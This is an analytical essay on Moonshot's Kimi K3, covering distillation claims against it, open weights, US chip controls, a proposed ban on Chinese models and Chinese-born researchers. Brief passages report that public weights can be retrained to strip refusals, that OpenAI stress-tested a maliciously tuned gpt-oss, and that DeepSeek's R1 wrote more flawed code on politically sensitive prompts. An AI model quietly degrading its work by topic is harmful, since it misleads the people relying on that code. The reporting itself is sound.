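Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's chief executive told a congressional hearing that K3 had distilled his company's model, according to *杨植麟和Kimi，拿了DeepSeek的旧剧本*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

Users found some evidence for this. One reported that K3 calls itself Claude about one time in ten. This is weak evidence on its own, because the web is full of conversations with Claude and a model can pick up the name from them. Others noticed that K3's reasoning has some of Claude's small habits, such as ending with decisions about formatting. This similarity is somewhat stronger evidence.

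The disagreement is mainly about how much distillation helped. Mowshowitz considers it clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. He quotes researcher Gavin Leech's guess that distillation accounts for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains and training aimed at the benchmarks accounts for 25%. Lambert thinks distillation from American models contributed at most a small part. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Florian Brand, an engineer at Prime Intellect, says the concerns are largely overblown because distillation takes up only a short stretch of training and American labs do it too.

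None of them has seen Moonshot's training data, so their percentages are guesses. But they agree that copying cannot explain most of K3's ability, and Moonshot's published architecture changes are real engineering work.

Jin does not seem to have taken a side in any dated post. Distillation does not change K3's price or quality for someone choosing a model. It matters more to the argument that Chinese labs can build such models cheaply, because a lab that learns from Claude benefits from money Anthropic has already spent.

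### What others can build

American companies were already building on Kimi models before K3. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for its own model, Composer 2. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work, and that the American lab Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Cursor's example best supports Jin's case because Cursor needed the weights themselves, whereas DoorDash could have paid to use a closed model for the same work.

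Open weights also helped Moonshot when it ran short of processors. Three days after announcing K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because it could not keep up with demand. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. Moonshot released them in late July, and hosts including Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks offered K3 immediately, according to 智东西's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”*. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its training software, which other labs can learn from without running K3.

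Few people can run K3 themselves. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least 18 H100s. In practice that means three machines with eight each, which together cost about $1,580 a day. DeepSeek's models have grown too. V4 Flash fit on two H200s, but Yotta Labs recommends eight for V4.1 Flash. As open models get larger, the claim that "anyone can build on them" is increasingly true only of companies that can afford the servers.

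Moonshot's license for K2 was close to the permissive MIT license, with the main added requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. K3 is a better model, but its license is more restrictive, so companies have less freedom to build products on it. Researchers can still study K3's weights, but the argument from openness is weaker for K3 than for K2 or the MIT-licensed V4.1 Flash.

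A Chinese lab can also keep its next model closed. Lambert thinks most Chinese labs first released weights to win users and attention. Alibaba long kept its largest Qwen models closed, but in July 2026 it promised to release the weights of a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Companies that have already downloaded a model can keep using it under its existing license, but they have no guarantee of getting the next one.

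## His views on chip controls, model restrictions and Chinese researchers

The American government could also stop companies from using Chinese models already released. Jin has said little about such restrictions. His one clear dated comment is about OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to hold back an open-weight model. He does not seem to have a dated post on chip export controls, the proposed ban on Chinese models, or how many Chinese-born researchers work in American labs. These disputes matter to his case because they affect which Chinese models get built and who can use them.

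### OpenAI's delayed open model

When DeepSeek became famous, OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since 2019. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI’s Secret Strategy for Its Open Models*. He promised an open model for early summer 2025, but in June he postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025).

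That same month, Jin wrote that friends at OpenAI had told him to expect a strong open reasoning model in July. On July 11, Altman confirmed that the launch had been set for the following week but announced a second delay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

This time Altman gave safety as the reason. OpenAI wanted to run more tests and review "high-risk areas", because once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can filter requests, retrain the model or withdraw it. If the weights are public, people who have downloaded them can keep using the flawed version and train away its refusals.

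Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the same day, and some people guessed that OpenAI was afraid of the comparison. On July 13 Jin called that rumor "fun" but said he had heard something else. In the post, which Gizmodo reproduced in part, he wrote that OpenAI's model was much smaller than K2 and "super powerful". He added that OpenAI had found "a big issue just before release" and that the reason, which he couldn't share, was "frankly absurd". Gizmodo also suggested that OpenAI might have to retrain the model.

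OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5. Jin was right about the size, since the larger one has about an eighth as many parameters as K2. Fortune (2025) reported that the larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller one on a Mac laptop. "Super powerful" was fair for models that small, because the larger one performed close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models at the time, in OpenAI's own tests.

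His account of the cause is harder to judge. The "big issue" may have been a safety problem, in which case he and Altman were both right. The length of the delay doesn't help much, because even a complete retraining was just about possible in the 25 days between Altman's announcement and the release. According to OpenAI's documentation, the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which 3,500 processors could do in that time. Jin's accuracy about the date and size suggests he had real contacts at OpenAI, but many employees would have known those facts, and probably far fewer knew what had gone wrong.

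The post also doesn't show that he objects to safety delays. He called an unnamed reason absurd, and it may have been an embarrassing mistake that had little to do with safety. In its 2024 profile, Hyperbolic quotes him as wanting to help advance AI in "safe and open ways", but the quote doesn't show which he would choose if the two conflicted. Hyperbolic hosted base models, which haven't learned to refuse harmful requests. This is only weak evidence that he was fairly relaxed about misuse, because Meta had already published the weights of Llama's base model, so hosting it added little risk. He doesn't seem to have named any AI capability that would justify keeping weights private.

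Users waited about three weeks longer, but the delay let OpenAI finish its tests while it could still act on a bad result. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They found that even this version did worse than the company's closed model o3, and was at most slightly more capable than existing open models in biology.

That second result limits the case for waiting. Holding back a model prevents little harm if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. The case is much stronger when a lab's model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability.

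### Chip export controls

Export controls are US rules that limit which chips, chipmaking tools and AI models companies may supply abroad, especially to China. Jin's other views give him reasons both to support and to oppose these controls, so his position can't be inferred from them. He wants GPUs to be cheap, and during a shortage every processor Nvidia sells to China leaves one fewer for American start-ups to rent. But he also wants good Chinese models, and Chinese labs need processors to train them.

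Both sides of the debate over chip controls use the models he praises as evidence. After DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing more efficiently. A reply in The Wire China the next month pointed out that American labs with plenty of chips were also making smaller and cheaper models. Scarcity may encourage a lab to save computing, but it also leaves less for experiments and larger models.

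Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended the controls in a January 2025 essay. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year for everyone, and that labs spend the savings on more capable models. On this view, R1 fit an existing trend, and access to chips would matter more as the best models came to need millions of them.

The history of Muon gives Amodei some support. Moonshot published its work on the optimizer, so an American lab with ten times as many GPUs can use the same method. A chip shortage may push a Chinese lab to find a way to use less compute, but once the lab publishes it, rivals with more chips can use it too and regain their advantage.

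Chinese labs also complain about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot turned away new subscribers after announcing K3, which also fits a shortage, though a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm an American company too.

Money is part of the problem for other Chinese companies. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the labs' lack of computing to both export controls and limited capital. Even without the controls, Alibaba would have much less to spend than Microsoft. It planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than a quarter of the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025.

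Chinese chips can partly replace Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. At that rate, a lab needs five Huawei chips to replace three H100s, before any extra software work. The Council also calculates that Nvidia's H200 has nine times the processing power the export thresholds allow, so letting China buy large numbers of H200s would undo much of the restriction.

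K3 would be strong evidence against the controls if Moonshot had trained it on chips it could buy legally. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. If he is right, K3 shows that enforcement is weak but tells us little about what a Chinese lab could do without those chips.

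The controls matter less for running a finished model. Feng also reported that Alibaba's own chips and Huawei's 910C could run K3 when Moonshot released the weights.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese labs. A gap of about six months between K3 and the leading American models fits that conclusion, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls.

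### The proposed ban on Chinese models

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced K3, US officials discussed ways to limit American companies' use of Chinese models. According to an essay on the legal site Just Security, their ideas included an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions that involve Chinese models, a ban on government use, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Some officials also suggested export controls, which the essay calls puzzling because American companies would be importing the models.

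David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, drew a different lesson from K3. He warned that the United States could lose the AI race and argued for regulating American companies lightly, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nearly 200 start-ups opposed a ban on July 24, warning that it would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. On the same day, the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft and other industry leaders signed a letter defending open models. They wrote that open systems "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable and widely available", as *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. Sacks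 and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

Many of the people who signed had a commercial interest too. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and Microsoft rents them out.

The start-ups' warning is probably too strong for companies that only need cheap output, since many could switch to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for about the price of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A ban would do more damage to a company like Cursor, which trained its own model from Kimi's weights. Cursor would have to start again from another open model, probably a weaker one.

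Amodei replied on Monday, July 27, in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on Chinese models would do little about his main worry because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Moonshot released K3's weights that same day, so anyone planning an attack could download them, whatever the law required of American companies.

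Amodei did not accept everything in the letter, however. He denied that open weights necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that reach authoritarian governments;
- action against "industrial-scale distillation";
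- mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Critics considered this effectively a ban. Techdirt claimed in the full title of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company wants to ban "everything that makes them good". That is unfair to the testing proposal, which would cover Anthropic's own models and exempt weaker open models.

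But the critics have a point about testing models from foreign labs. The US government cannot make Moonshot submit a model before publishing it in Beijing. It could forbid American companies to host or sell untested models, but then Moonshot's model would be banned from American clouds if the lab refused to cooperate. The government could avoid this by testing the published weights itself. That would be too late to prevent the release, but American companies would learn what they were running.

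Distillation is also hard to police by law. China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as baseless, in a statement translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. As evidence, the ministry cited how soon Chinese models follow American ones. That proves little, because a lab can start collecting a new model's answers on the day it comes out.

Anthropic has since turned to technical defenses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

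The evidence for restrictions is stronger for sensitive uses. A second essay at Just Security cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws up to 50% more often when the prompt touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The test doesn't show that anyone planned this, and training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules might have caused it by accident. A defense contractor has good reason to avoid such a model either way. The essay adds that code written at a start-up can later end up in a defense system, so a rule that covers only government offices would miss some of the risk. But it argues that a rushed ban would fail, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

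By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban. It also had not responded to the distillation charges by adding Chinese model makers to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign firms. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, The Record reported. These recommendations are much narrower than a general ban, and most start-ups could keep using Kimi or DeepSeek under them.

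Jin's praise for K3 does not show where he stood in this dispute. Amodei, who accused Moonshot of copying Claude, also opposed a ban, and someone who admires the model could still want to keep it out of power stations.

### Chinese-born researchers in American labs

According to Hyperbolic's profile, Jin earned his bachelor's degree at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China before moving to the United States for his doctorate. Many AI researchers have taken the same path.

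A leaked list from July 2025 gives an idea of how common this is at the top of the field. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reported that half of Meta's new research team was Chinese and 75% were first-generation immigrants. The list covers one unusually well-paid team, so it can't give a figure for American labs as a whole, and a person's origin does not establish their citizenship.

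The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at one, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. That is close to the long-term stay rate of around 90% for Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate, despite five years of worsening US-China relations. But the sample includes only people who had already settled in the United States, so it can't show whether younger researchers still want to come. It also leaves out researchers who never left China, and DeepSeek has hired many of its staff straight from Chinese universities.

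These figures make it hard to describe AI as a race between Chinese and American talent, since some of the best Chinese-trained researchers work for American labs. They are a weaker argument against describing it as a race between governments. A researcher from Wuhan who works at Meta improves Meta's models, but Washington still decides which chips Meta's Chinese competitors can buy. At a 2026 conference in Shanghai, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI, according to Scientific American. The United States benefits from Chinese researchers only as long as they want to stay, so treating them as a security risk could help the Chinese labs that Washington is trying to slow down.
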